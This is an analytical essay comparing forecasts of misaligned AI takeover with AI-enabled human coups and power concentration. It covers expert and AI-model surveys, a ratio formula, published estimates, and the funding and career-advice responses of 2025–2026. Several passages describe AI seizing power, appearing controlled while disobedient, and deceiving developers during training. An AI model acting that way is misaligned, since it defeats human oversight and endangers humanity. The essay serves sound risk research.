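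Even so, the forecast suggests a chance of 25% or higher that at least one of the eight democracies falls, because at least two have to fall for the count to rise from two to four. But this is the total risk in a world of rapid progress, including democracies that would have failed anyway, so it overstates the risk that AI adds.

This 25% and the 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 both assume rapid progress, but they don't show that experts consider human tyranny five times as likely as AI takeover. The categories don't match well, and the events differ greatly in severity, since the first requires two countries to get a worse rating and the second requires more than 800 million people to die. If the panel had been asked about a permanent world dictatorship, which is closer in severity to AI takeover, its estimate would surely have been far below 25%.

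### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began putting similar questions to four leading AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and publishing the answers on a dashboard. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits a probability with its reasons.

The models' median probability for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than the human experts' 2% and 5%. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The dashboard also tracks "AI-enabled human disempowerment", which is closer to a question about control, but the phrase could describe either an AI takeover or a dictatorship.

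There is some reason to trust AI forecasters. In July 2026 a model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to less traditional ones. Questions about a catastrophe by 2100 are far from traditional, because nobody can check a model's record on such events.

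For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the all-causes question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine learning researchers. The models had no web access, and each answered five times at each of its reasoning settings.

The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the human researchers, the same range ran from 0% to 70%. More expensive models tend to be more capable, and the typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to about 13% among the most expensive. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates, but it raised the upper end of their ranges.

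Kauk warns that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably echo what humans have written, including published surveys. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers' training choices also shape the answers. Agreement among 241 models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each studied the question for themselves.

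Estimates from models released since March 2026 are even closer together than those from older models. Kauk suggests that newer models may understand their own abilities better, but notes that they may simply share more training data. One test would be to train a model on data that excludes published risk estimates and see whether its estimate is still 10%.

### Why 88 to 0 is not a ratio

Each model also had to choose the most likely primary cause from four options. Kauk's prompt defined them roughly as follows, and the percentages are the shares of answers that named each one:

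- **Rogue AI, 88%.** Humans struggle to control agents far more intelligent than themselves, for example because an AI seeks power or only appears to be under control.
- **AI race, 10%.** Competition pushes people to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it. Militaries might automate warfare, or companies might automate work until everyone depends on AI.
- **Organizational risks, about 1%.** A company with a poor safety culture has a catastrophic accident, lets its AI leak or ignores its own staff's warnings.
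- **Malicious use, about 0%.** People intentionally use AI to cause widespread harm, through bioterrorism, by releasing uncontrolled AI agents, or through propaganda, censorship and surveillance.

Each model could name only one cause, so the shares show how many models named each cause, not how much more likely they rated AI takeover than human misuse. If every model gave rogue AI 40% of the risk, malicious use 35%, the race 15% and organizations 10%, all 241 would name rogue AI. The result would be 100 to 0, although the two leading causes were almost equally likely. It would be the same if every model thought malicious use practically impossible.

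For the same reason, multiplying the 10% total by 88% does not give an 8.8% chance of catastrophe from rogue AI. To estimate that chance, Kauk would have needed to ask each model to divide its total among the causes.

The options would still have been a problem. None describes a person or small group seizing power. A coup like Nathan Reeves's, the fictional official with obedient AI, fits best under malicious use, but the examples there would make a reader think of terrorists and censors. The race option comes closest to an outcome with no one in control, since it includes growing dependence on AI, but it also covers accidents in automated wars. The models, like the human researchers before them, may also have read the main question as excluding human dictatorships.

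### Asking about dictatorship directly

Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal poll on an AI company's website, asked 37 models how likely it was that a government, a tech company leader or someone else would misuse advanced AI to enable an authoritarian or totalitarian government "that could practically not be removed from power". Sixteen models chose 20–33%, the most common answer. Thirteen chose a higher range, and none chose the lowest, 0–2%.

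These answers can be consistent with a 10% total risk and almost no votes for malicious use, because a dictatorship that nobody can remove may rule only one country, leaving most of humanity outside it. The poll also set no deadline and did not specify whether strengthening an existing authoritarian government counted. Several models cited surveillance in China, where AI could entrench a government without a coup. OpenAI's o3 supplied its own interpretation and gave about a 25% chance that at least one major AI power would have such a regime by mid-century.

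The poll is weak evidence about the real probability for the same reasons as Kauk's study, and it was conducted less carefully. It does show that the answers depend heavily on the question, since models from the same developers can give answers that appear to rate human misuse as a negligible risk in one survey and a serious danger in another.

The main forecasting sites do not appear to have a question about AI-enabled dictatorship, so there are few human forecasts for comparison. The closest question is Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which stood at 34% in March 2025 with very few traders. The question came from a Forecasting Research Institute study of which questions AI experts found most informative about catastrophic risk. Its title names AI as the cause but doesn't specify whether a person, an AI system or no one gains the power.

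Other questions leave out AI. *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?*, which originated on Metaculus, covers dictatorship in general. In January 2025, the 147 forecasters on Metaculus' *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* gave Syria 80%, Haiti 67%, and Mali and Libya 60% each. A coup in those countries needs no advanced technology, whereas Davidson worries most about the country that leads in AI.

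A forecasting question about AI-enabled dictatorship would be easier to settle than one about extinction, because there would be survivors to judge the outcome. The question's writer would have to decide how large a part AI must play, perhaps by requiring that automated forces or an AI system's secret loyalty made the seizure of power possible. But a secret loyalty might go undiscovered for years, and a dictator who controlled the investigators could prevent its discovery altogether.

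## Why the ratio of AI takeover to human power grab differs so much

Davidson's estimates for an AI takeover and a coup in the United States are equal. Someone much more pessimistic about alignment who accepted the AI Futures Project's lowest guess for a takeover by a chief executive would think an AI takeover more than a hundred times as likely. The ratios differ partly because people disagree about alignment, politics and what to count, and partly because dividing one probability by the other turns modest disagreements about each into a very large disagreement about the ratio.

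### The formula

Let *a* be the probability of AI takeover, and *h* the probability of a power grab given that no AI takeover happens. The unconditional probability of a power grab is then (1 − *a*) × *h*, and the takeover-to-power-grab ratio is:

ratio = *a* / ((1 − *a*) × *h*)

The table below uses 2% and 20% for *h*, the lowest and highest guesses from the AI Futures Project for a chief executive becoming dictator. For *a*, it uses Davidson's estimate of 10%, 50% as roughly the lowest value consistent with Kokotajlo's "more likely than not", and 70% to represent a more pessimistic view. The 70% does not come from any published estimate of AI takeover.

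| Probability of AI takeover (*a*) | Ratio if *h* is 2% | Ratio if *h* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 |
| 70% | 117 | 12 |

Raising *h* tenfold divides the ratio by ten. Raising *a* has a stronger effect, because it makes AI takeover more likely and also reduces the share of futures in which people could seize power. If two forecasters agree on *h* but one puts *a* at 10% and the other at 70%, their ratios differ 21-fold. The second forecaster's probability of AI takeover is seven times as high, and the share of futures in which people could seize power is 30% instead of 90%.

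In practice *h* may also depend on *a*. The AI Futures Project expects governments to watch companies more closely if alignment is hard. If that is right, a forecaster who becomes more pessimistic about alignment should raise *a* and lower *h*, and both changes increase the ratio.

The formula leaves out power grabs that end in an AI takeover. Suppose *a* is 30%, *h* is 10%, and in 6% of futures a dictator takes power and later loses it to his AI. Counting those futures as power grabs too lowers the ratio from a little over 4 to 2.3.

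### The published figures

Few people have published probabilities for both AI takeover and human power grabs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates about a 35% chance of misaligned AI takeover and about a 50% chance that AI development goes catastrophically wrong in any way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, wrote in a 2026 forum comment that an AI takeover within ten years was about 35% likely.

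Two other estimates also give some probability to AI catastrophes other than misaligned takeover. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance to an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI takeover by 2100, about four fifths of its total for AI. A reviewer of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave a 2.6% chance to misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

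| Estimate | AI takeover | Human power grab | Ratio | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, 2025 | 2.6% | at most 8% | at least 0.3 | The 8% covers all other AI catastrophes, "in the near future" |
| Alexander, 2026 | at least 20% | at most 24% | at least 0.8 | The 24% includes war, disease and partly misaligned AI; no fixed date |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | at most 24% | at least 0.9 | The 24% includes war and unwise commitments; mostly within ten years of powerful AI |
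| Davidson, 2025 | 10% | 10% | about 1 | Coups in the United States only; no deadline in August |
| Greenblatt | 35% | at most about 15% | about 2.3 or more | The 15% covers all other catastrophes; no deadline |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | at most about 6% | at least 4 | The 6% covers all other AI catastrophes; to 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | above 50% (Kokotajlo only, 2026) | 2% to 20%, given no AI takeover | 5 to 50 if *a* is 50% | Chief executives only; two different sources; no deadline |
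| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5%, later above 10% | none | none | To 2070 |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | 35% | none | none | Within ten years |

A ratio given as "at least" some number is calculated by counting everything other than AI takeover as a human power grab. The true ratio is higher if that remainder includes wars, accidents and other disasters. But these remainders mostly leave out power grabs that turn out tolerably, and counting those could lower the ratio. Greenblatt also leaves tolerable AI takeovers out of his 50%, so his remainder could be slightly larger than 15%.

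The AI Futures Project's range overstates the ratio of AI takeover to human power grab because it covers only power grabs by a single chief executive. If including presidents and small groups doubled the probability of a power grab, the ratio would fall from between 5 and 50 to between 2.5 and 25.

Davidson is the only one here who gave a separate probability for each outcome, though the two probabilities cover different territories. If the outcomes never occur together, his numbers imply an *h* of about 11%, well within the AI Futures Project's range. Keeping that *h* and raising the probability of AI takeover from 10% to 50% increases the ratio from 1 to 9. So he and Kokotajlo may disagree more about whether AI would take over than about whether people would seize power if it didn't.

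### How hard alignment is

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, whoever builds it. Training rewards behavior, and many different motives can produce the same behavior. In one of the book's examples, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red may really care about bright colors, smooth arm movements or approving looks. The difference begins to matter once the AI is clever enough to get what it wants in other ways. The book compares this with evolution, which gave people desires that led to children, but people then invented contraception.

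*The Problem*, a summary of MIRI's case, argues that AI could pass quickly from human ability to far beyond it. Within a year, Go AI went from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. If general abilities advanced that fast, AI would spend little time strong enough to win a coup for someone but too weak to take power for itself.

On this view, a plotter who built superintelligence would die with everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have published a probability for power grabs, but almost any figure would imply a very high ratio. With *a* at 95%, even an *h* of 20% gives a ratio of 95. This assumes that someone builds superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban.

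Their reviewer got 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five steps: a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that no near miss leads people to shut the agents down, and 80% that the agents could then kill or disempower everyone.

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026

If the reviewer had given 90% to each of the two alignment failures, the estimate for AI takeover would be about 23%. Assuming the other catastrophes stayed just as likely in futures without an AI takeover, the ratio would rise from about 0.3 to almost 4, even though the reviewer's opinion of politicians and chief executives had not changed.

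Greenblatt and Shlegeris fall between these extremes. Shlegeris's figure also depends on fast progress, since it covers only ten years. He said his view of how quickly AI would become superintelligent was close to the AI Futures Project's. He does not appear to have published a figure for power grabs. Combining his 35% with the range of 2% to 20%, which is not his, would give a ratio between about 3 and 27.

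Better alignment can lower *a* and raise *h*. Davidson told AXRP that a president whose robot army only seemed loyal might still stage a coup, but would later lose power to misaligned AI. If the army were loyal, the result would be a lasting human dictatorship instead.

### How far one project leads

Anyone who wants to seize power with AI has to contend with AI that other people control. On AXRP, Davidson gave two reasons why arms manufacturers don't stage coups today. Armed forces buy from several companies, which would have to conspire, and the soldiers who operate the weapons are committed to the law. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for the soldiers. If one company's AI also designed all the weapons, that company wouldn't need to win over other manufacturers.

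AI takeover depends less on such a lead, since several companies could have the same training flaw. Suppose *a* is 30%. If one company is far ahead and *h* is 10%, the ratio is about 4. If several companies are close and *h* is 2%, the ratio is about 21. If that competition also made the companies careless and raised *a* to 40%, the ratio would be about 33. A high ratio can therefore be partly good news, because it may mean that power grabs have become less likely.

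Filan suggested that the gaps between the leading companies might stay small, because employees change jobs and companies spy on one another.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will give anyone such sudden power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative but take concentrated power and authoritarian uses of AI seriously. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, partly because that would concentrate power.

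They do not appear to have published a figure for either kind of takeover, and they have argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. A ratio would reveal little about their position anyway, because forecasters who think both dangers remote can have very different ratios. If *a* is 0.5%, for example, the ratio is about 0.5 when *h* is 1% and about 5 when *h* is 0.1%.

### Checks on leaders

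Davidson takes power grabs seriously partly because the motive is common. He told AXRP that many people want more power, and that the people who control AI will by default already have a lot of it. Few people want to kill everyone, which is one reason he worries more about coups than about terrorists with engineered diseases.

Davidson gives Hungary and Venezuela as examples of countries that gradually lost their checks on leaders without the help of AI. He thinks American law might allow a president to have a loyal robot army because the framers of the Constitution, who clearly intended to limit the president's control over the military, did not foresee robots. Filan added that the Supreme Court tends to follow the Constitution's text rather than the intention behind it.

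A government strong enough to stop a chief executive might seize power itself. Someone could therefore accept a 2% chance that a chief executive seizes power and still give power grabs as a whole a much higher probability, because a president might do so.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to adjust *h* in both directions. Duvenaud, one of its co-authors, described liberal democracy to Wiblin as a historical "aberration", and rulers who no longer need their citizens would face weaker checks. But the paper also casts doubt on whether rulers would keep control of their own AI systems, so a dictatorship might not last. Duvenaud and his co-authors do not appear to have published a probability for power grabs. Duvenaud's 70% to 80% for doom does not separate AI takeover from other outcomes, so it can't serve as the ratio's numerator.

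### What counts as a takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt counts an outcome as AI takeover only if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, no human group controls them, and they did not acquire that power through deals with people that the AIs largely honored. Carlsmith's definition could include misaligned AIs that grew rich by selling useful services and kept all their agreements, but Greenblatt's would not.

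Definitions of power grabs vary too. Rose Hadshar co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, but according to her interviewer at 80,000 Hours, she thinks that focusing on active power grabs might miss other ways for power to become extremely concentrated. For instance, a wealthy elite could gradually gain control of a country without a coup. Counting such cases as power grabs would lower the ratio.

The ratios also differ because Greenblatt excludes cases in which power later spreads out again or the people who hold it act reasonably, while Davidson counts every coup.

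Suppose a forecaster expects 20 AI takeovers in a hundred futures and 10 coups in the United States. Five of the coups lead to control of the world, and two of those five turn out terribly. The same forecast gives a ratio of AI takeovers to coups of 2 if every coup counts, 4 if only global dictatorships count, and 10 if only the terrible ones do.

### Which takeover would be worse?

In a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson argued that human takeover might deserve more attention than AI takeover, even if it is less likely, because it could be worse. He first compared ordinary people with today's AI systems. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people can still benefit from both. Developers try to reward AI only for good behavior, and they can monitor its actions and even its reasoning much more closely than a society can monitor its members.

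But the relevant comparison is between a person and an AI that have both seized power, and Davidson accepts that this makes AI look worse. People know less about the values of future AI systems than about human values, so the systems that take over might have values very far from the average. A takeover would also suggest that alignment had failed.

He replies that training might fail only partially, by not making an AI obedient but still making it care about people. Whether an AI seizes power depends more on how willing it is to cooperate and accept correction than on its long-term goals, so a takeover would be strong evidence of disobedience but weaker evidence of bad goals.

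A person who seizes power is probably more self-obsessed and callous than most. People may also torment others out of sadism or revenge, which Davidson thinks is less likely for AI. They are also more likely than AI to make enormous mistakes, though a ruler could avoid those by taking advice from AI.

Davidson saw a serious weakness in his argument. Future training may consist mostly of automated tasks, such as programming, that reward efficiency and success rather than kindness. An AI trained that way might use the future for something with almost no value to people. He still leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human power grab.

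On LessWrong, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied to the Forethought note that Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. He thought the argument would hold if companies kept training AI mostly on existing text, with small amounts of feedback on its behavior. But he expected much more training that rewards results, as OpenAI had used for its o1 model, and thought this would make alignment much harder and AI takeover both more likely and worse.

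If Hubinger is right, the people with the highest estimates for AI takeover also have the most reason to fear its consequences. Davidson's argument should then appeal mainly to people whose ratio is already low.

Another commenter objected that a capable enough system would behave well during training regardless of its goals. Davidson's case relies on developers noticing and discouraging selfish behavior, which becomes harder once the AI is better at deception than they are at detecting it.

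The participants also disagreed about extinction. One argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas many of the goals a misaligned AI might have would lead to extinction. Another replied that past conquerors, even Hitler, needed human supporters, but a dictator with advanced AI could replace everyone with artificial companions he liked better. The first commenter thought most people, including cruel ones, would still want love, respect or fear from other humans. As long as people are alive, a terrible regime might eventually give way to a better one.

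Greenblatt thinks AI takeover would probably not kill everyone. In his notes for Redwood Research, he guesses that it would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Keeping people alive would probably cost an AI less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. He gives about an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight reason to spare people, and an 80% chance that a slight reason would be enough to stop it from killing them as a side effect of industrial growth:

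0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

The takeover itself could still kill many people. One commenter found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that AI would care even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%. Greenblatt also expects survivors to lose their power and the long-term future to be much less good, even if fewer people die.

### When severity reverses the order

One way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply each outcome's probability by the share of the future's value it would destroy. Suppose *a* and *h* are both 20%. The unconditional probability of a power grab is 16%, so AI takeover is 1.25 times as likely. Now suppose an AI takeover would destroy half of the future's value and a human takeover three quarters:

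AI takeover: 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

Human power grab: 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12

Here, a human power grab is less likely than AI takeover but has the larger expected loss, because it is 1.5 times as bad and AI takeover is only 1.25 times as likely. In general, a power grab has the larger expected loss when the factor by which it is worse than AI takeover exceeds the ratio of AI takeover's probability to its own.

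This becomes much harder at higher ratios. With *a* at 50% and *h* at 20%, human takeover would have to be more than five times as bad. If AI takeover destroyed 80% of the future's value, even a dictatorship that destroyed all of it would be only 1.25 times as bad. To reverse the order, a typical human takeover would have to lead to a future much worse than an empty universe, such as one full of torture. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion considered human rule of that kind worse than extinction, but the argument would also require it to be common enough to dominate the average.

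If AI takeover and human takeover are equally likely, the worse one is more important. Davidson gave about 10% to each and had leaned towards thinking human takeover was worse, yet he told AXRP that coups were "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance. This is possibly because many coups in the United States might never become a takeover of the world. He put coups first only after taking into account how few people work on them.

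## 2025 and 2026: effects on funding, research and career advice

In a February 2026 survey, many people who lead work on existential risk said they wanted more of that work to go into preventing power grabs. The organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees before the event, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

These 59 respondents gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The organizers did not ask anyone to divide this risk by cause or by who would end up in control. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. Another counted a future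 as disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's values survived.

### What the attendees wanted to fund

The organizers did separate the causes in a question about priorities. Attendees rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less into each area, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 chose "more" or "much more". Work on "better futures", meaning efforts to make the long-term future very good as well as avoid catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

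That last score is close to zero, about what it would be if nobody chose the extreme answers and "less" got eight more votes than "more". The lean towards "less" came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI. People who expected AGI sooner also tended to give a higher total risk, though the correlation was weak.

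The scores don't mean that attendees thought a power grab more likely than an AI takeover. Someone who gives AI takeover 20% and a power grab 5% could still want to move money towards preventing power grabs if hardly anyone works on that. One respondent wrote that their answers mostly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Another thought politicians and the public might find human takeover easier to understand. A third expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, but saw those agencies as a likely source of an authoritarian state.

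The survey had no separate probabilities, so nobody can check whether the people who thought human takeover most likely also wanted to spend the most on addressing it.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, criticized the survey in the comments. He wrote that the organizers invited people partly because they already held similar views, then put memos by prominent people on the reading list, several of which argued for prioritizing AI-enabled human takeover. He said they then polled the attendees and presented the results as the opinion of leaders in the field. He called this an echo chamber and guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

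Kulveit also found the question about priorities ambiguous. Some attendees may have wanted every area to grow and answered "more" throughout. Others may have assumed a fixed budget and so had to give some areas negative scores to offset increases elsewhere. He was therefore not surprised by the slightly negative score for misaligned AI.

One of the organizers accepted that the attendees were a selected group and that some had seen the agenda and memos before answering. But the organizers soon started ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and memos about the risks of aligned AI got many votes. The organizer also thought that many people had probably answered before reading any memos, but did not have the full data. If the survey recorded when each person answered, comparing early and late answers would help show whether the memos influenced them.

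The question's ambiguity mainly affects how to interpret the negative value. On either reading, attendees wanted additional money to go to work on human takeover before work on misaligned AI, and the 0.92-point gap is large on a five-point scale.

The selection of attendees is a more serious problem. Another commenter listed five groups that care about existential risk but don't belong to the circle Kulveit described, including MIRI and Pause AI's campaigners. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. MIRI's view of alignment implies that AI takeover is far more likely than a power grab, so the attendees would probably have given misaligned AI a higher score if more of them had shared that view.

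### What 80,000 Hours tells its readers

The career advice organization 80,000 Hours published its first page on the subject, *AI-enabled power grabs*, in April 2025. The page was short and, by its own account, largely based on *AI-enabled coups*. It described military coups, takeovers by AI developers, and the use of AI by political leaders to entrench themselves. It called for much more research and listed possible safeguards, such as inspections for secret loyalties, but gave no advice on who should work on them.

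Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups* with two others, then wrote a much longer replacement, *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, December 2025). It widened the subject from power grabs to any process that leaves a few people making all the important decisions about the future. Besides deliberate seizures of power, it covers the possibility that a company or country might become so rich that existing institutions no longer matter, or that most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and organize against it.

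In her main example, a handful of people end up running the world without a coup. A fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029, and the US government merges all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex holds only three of the nine seats, but the council's AI advisers all run on its technology and subtly favor it. When the president tries to stop Apex from merging with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the president drops the idea. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to. A forecaster who counts only illegitimate seizures of power might leave this future out.

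80,000 Hours gives extreme power concentration its top rating, "highest priority", but ranks power-seeking AI above it. In mid-2026 its website menu listed extreme power concentration second among its core problems, between power-seeking AI systems and engineered pandemics. Gradual disempowerment was in a separate group of "emerging priorities".

Hadshar gives no probability to support the ranking, but she cites forecasts for some of the conditions that would make power concentration possible. She takes the 2047 date for machines that can do every task from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, along with its median 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI. She also cites Metaculus forecasters, who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

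None of these figures covers whether someone tries to take power or whether others stop them. Davidson's estimate of 40% for each of those steps had been public since August, but Hadshar does not use it. She calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely" and the overall probability high enough to be very concerning.

The case for working on the risk depends much more on how neglected it is. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people at a handful of organizations who were trying to reduce it, and even fewer who were doing so full time. Nobody could say how hard the problem was to solve, because so few people had tried.

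Even so, the new profile advises most people to keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly, because few jobs exist and badly planned efforts could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble to seize power before others do. Hadshar recommends research that plotters can't easily use, and less confrontational language. The profile's new title uses "power concentration", which she considers less provocative than "power grabs". She tells the few who are well placed to help that the work is "pretty likely to be your best option". The version on 80,000 Hours' site in September 2026 had the same rating and advice.

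Hadshar also considers whether concentrated power might reduce other dangers. A single AI developer would end the race between companies, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help design a biological weapon. This objection matters most to someone who thinks AI takeover is many times as likely as a power grab. She replies that regulation and international agreements could also slow a race, and that the struggle to become the single developer might make people more reckless. She isn't sure whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks overall.

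### Who has offered money

The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund began supporting work on AI and concentrated power in 2024, before Davidson and the AI Futures Project published their estimates. The institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and the fund recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn to make. Longview Philanthropy started a program on the same topic in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a broader program for AI governance.

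| Program | Date | Money | Focus on AI and concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Applications reviewed from July and October 2024 | Up to $4 million | Entirely |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Freedom Track | Second half of 2024 | $3.29 million | Partly |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Freedom Track | 2025 | $13.99 million | Partly |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Closed January 25, 2026 | Typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant | Not a listed subject |
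| Longview Philanthropy | Closed July 2, 2026 | Typically $100,000 to $2 million a year per grant | Entirely |

The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* warned about surveillance states, corporate monopolies and a future that "would leave no human in charge at all", but gave no probability for any of them. The institute funded 13 projects. One grant paid the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to investigate how AI developers gain political and military influence. Another went to Formation Research, which planned a model for forecasting how likely different power structures are to become permanent, so in that case the funding came before the forecast.

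The Survival and Flourishing Fund created its Freedom Track in 2024, with evaluators who particularly value freedom. It asked for projects that would prevent AI from producing oppressive "concentrations of authority" in governments, companies or elsewhere. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), those evaluators recommended $3.29 million out of about $19 million that year.

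In 2025 the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended more than four times as much, but spending on power concentration may not have quadrupled, because evaluators often supported projects outside their own track, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The largest sum listed from the Freedom Track's evaluators, $1.56 million, went to MIRI, which is mainly worried about misaligned AI. Applications that aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all evaluators combined. Another $10.71 million went to applications aimed at both freedom and fairness, a category broad enough to include many kinds of AI safety work.

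Groups that had published or influenced divided estimates did very differently in that round:

- The AI Futures Project was recommended for $2.04 million, up from $505,000 in 2024.
- Kulveit's research group, ACS Research, was recommended for $706,000, up from $64,000.
- Forethought was recommended for $103,000, of which only $6,000 came from the Freedom Track's evaluators.

Some of this money depended on the groups raising matching donations. All three sums were for general support, so they don't show what the evaluators thought of any particular estimate. But Forethought received the smallest sum, which suggests that Davidson's 10% estimate for a coup wasn't driving the funding.

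Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance listed six subjects, including law, international governance and company policy. Its two examples of how AI could cause a catastrophe were malicious misuse and loss of control, but someone studying power grabs could have applied under "strategic analysis and threat modeling". After the call closed, the funder said it would put more staff time into finding and filling important gaps itself, so it may fund work on power concentration outside open calls.

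Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* is the most ambitious of the programs. It covers 12 areas, including secret loyalties, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, and AI systems that refuse to break the law. It also offers individuals about three months of funding to move into the field. Longview does not appear to have announced the total amount it awarded.

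Forethought has also tried to bring in new people. Its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed on February 1, 2026, offered funding, expert advice and help setting up projects, even to people with no definite plan.

All these sums are small compared with what other foundations spend to limit the power of AI companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit 500 million to curb AI developers influence* reports that a coalition called Humanity AI has committed $500 million. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for work on civil rights in the digital age. Most of this money is for work on harm that AI companies could do without anyone seizing a country. The funding suggests that concern about AI and power can attract a lot of money without an estimate of how likely a takeover is.

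### Probabilities, neglect and politics

The 2025 estimates cannot have prompted the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to start their programs, which began before any of those estimates existed. 80,000 Hours also published its first page three months before Davidson gave his 10% estimate for a coup in the United States, so that estimate cannot have prompted the page.

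Later programs could have used the estimates but didn't cite them. Longview Philanthropy says, "We lack detailed forecasts of how power concentration could unfold." It argues that some hard-to-reverse steps could plausibly happen within five years, and that the result might last for generations. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a research agenda on LessWrong, calls the problem important and neglected but leaves its size uncertain, and aims to map it "rather than forecasting it". The agenda also assumes that alignment is more or less solved, so it doesn't compare power grabs with AI takeover.

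In an informal comment on Hadshar's post *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that this risk seemed "equal or greater to me than AI takeover risk". The comment is the closest thing to separate estimates of the two risks from a funder. The grantmaker hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on power concentration by 2027, and invited them to apply for money to change careers.

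If "risk" means probability, the comment implies a takeover-to-power-grab ratio of 1 or less, about the same as Davidson's. But "risk" could also mean probability combined with severity. The grantmaker didn't explain how they reached the judgment. The comment links a comparison of the two dangers to an offer of funding, though it is one grantmaker's opinion and not a funder's policy.

Estimates may also have spread in conversation. Hadshar thanked Davidson and Kokotajlo, among others, for comments, discussion or disagreement. They could have persuaded her that power grabs were likely without her quoting a number. Funders also make many decisions privately, so they may have made calculations they didn't publish.

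Arguments based on neglect, by contrast, are easy to find. Davidson had called coups "much more neglected" than AI takeover, and both 80,000 Hours and Longview stress how few people work on the problem. In *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, Longview's program officer announced the new grants on the grounds that this might be one of the world's "most important and neglected problems".

A large difference in neglect makes the exact probabilities less important. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takeover is five times as likely as a power grab and equally bad, but that 20 times as many people are working to prevent it. Suppose also that doubling the number of people working on a problem halves what one more person can achieve. That person would then do four times as much good by working on power grabs:

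20 / 5 = 4

Under these assumptions, working on AI takeover is the better choice only if takeover is more than 20 times as likely as the other problem. Someone who puts this ratio at 1 and someone who puts it at 10 would therefore give the same career advice, although they disagree a lot about the future. Someone who puts it at 95, as a very pessimistic view of alignment might imply, would give the opposite advice. The calculation also assumes that both problems are equally easy to make progress on, and nobody knows whether they are.

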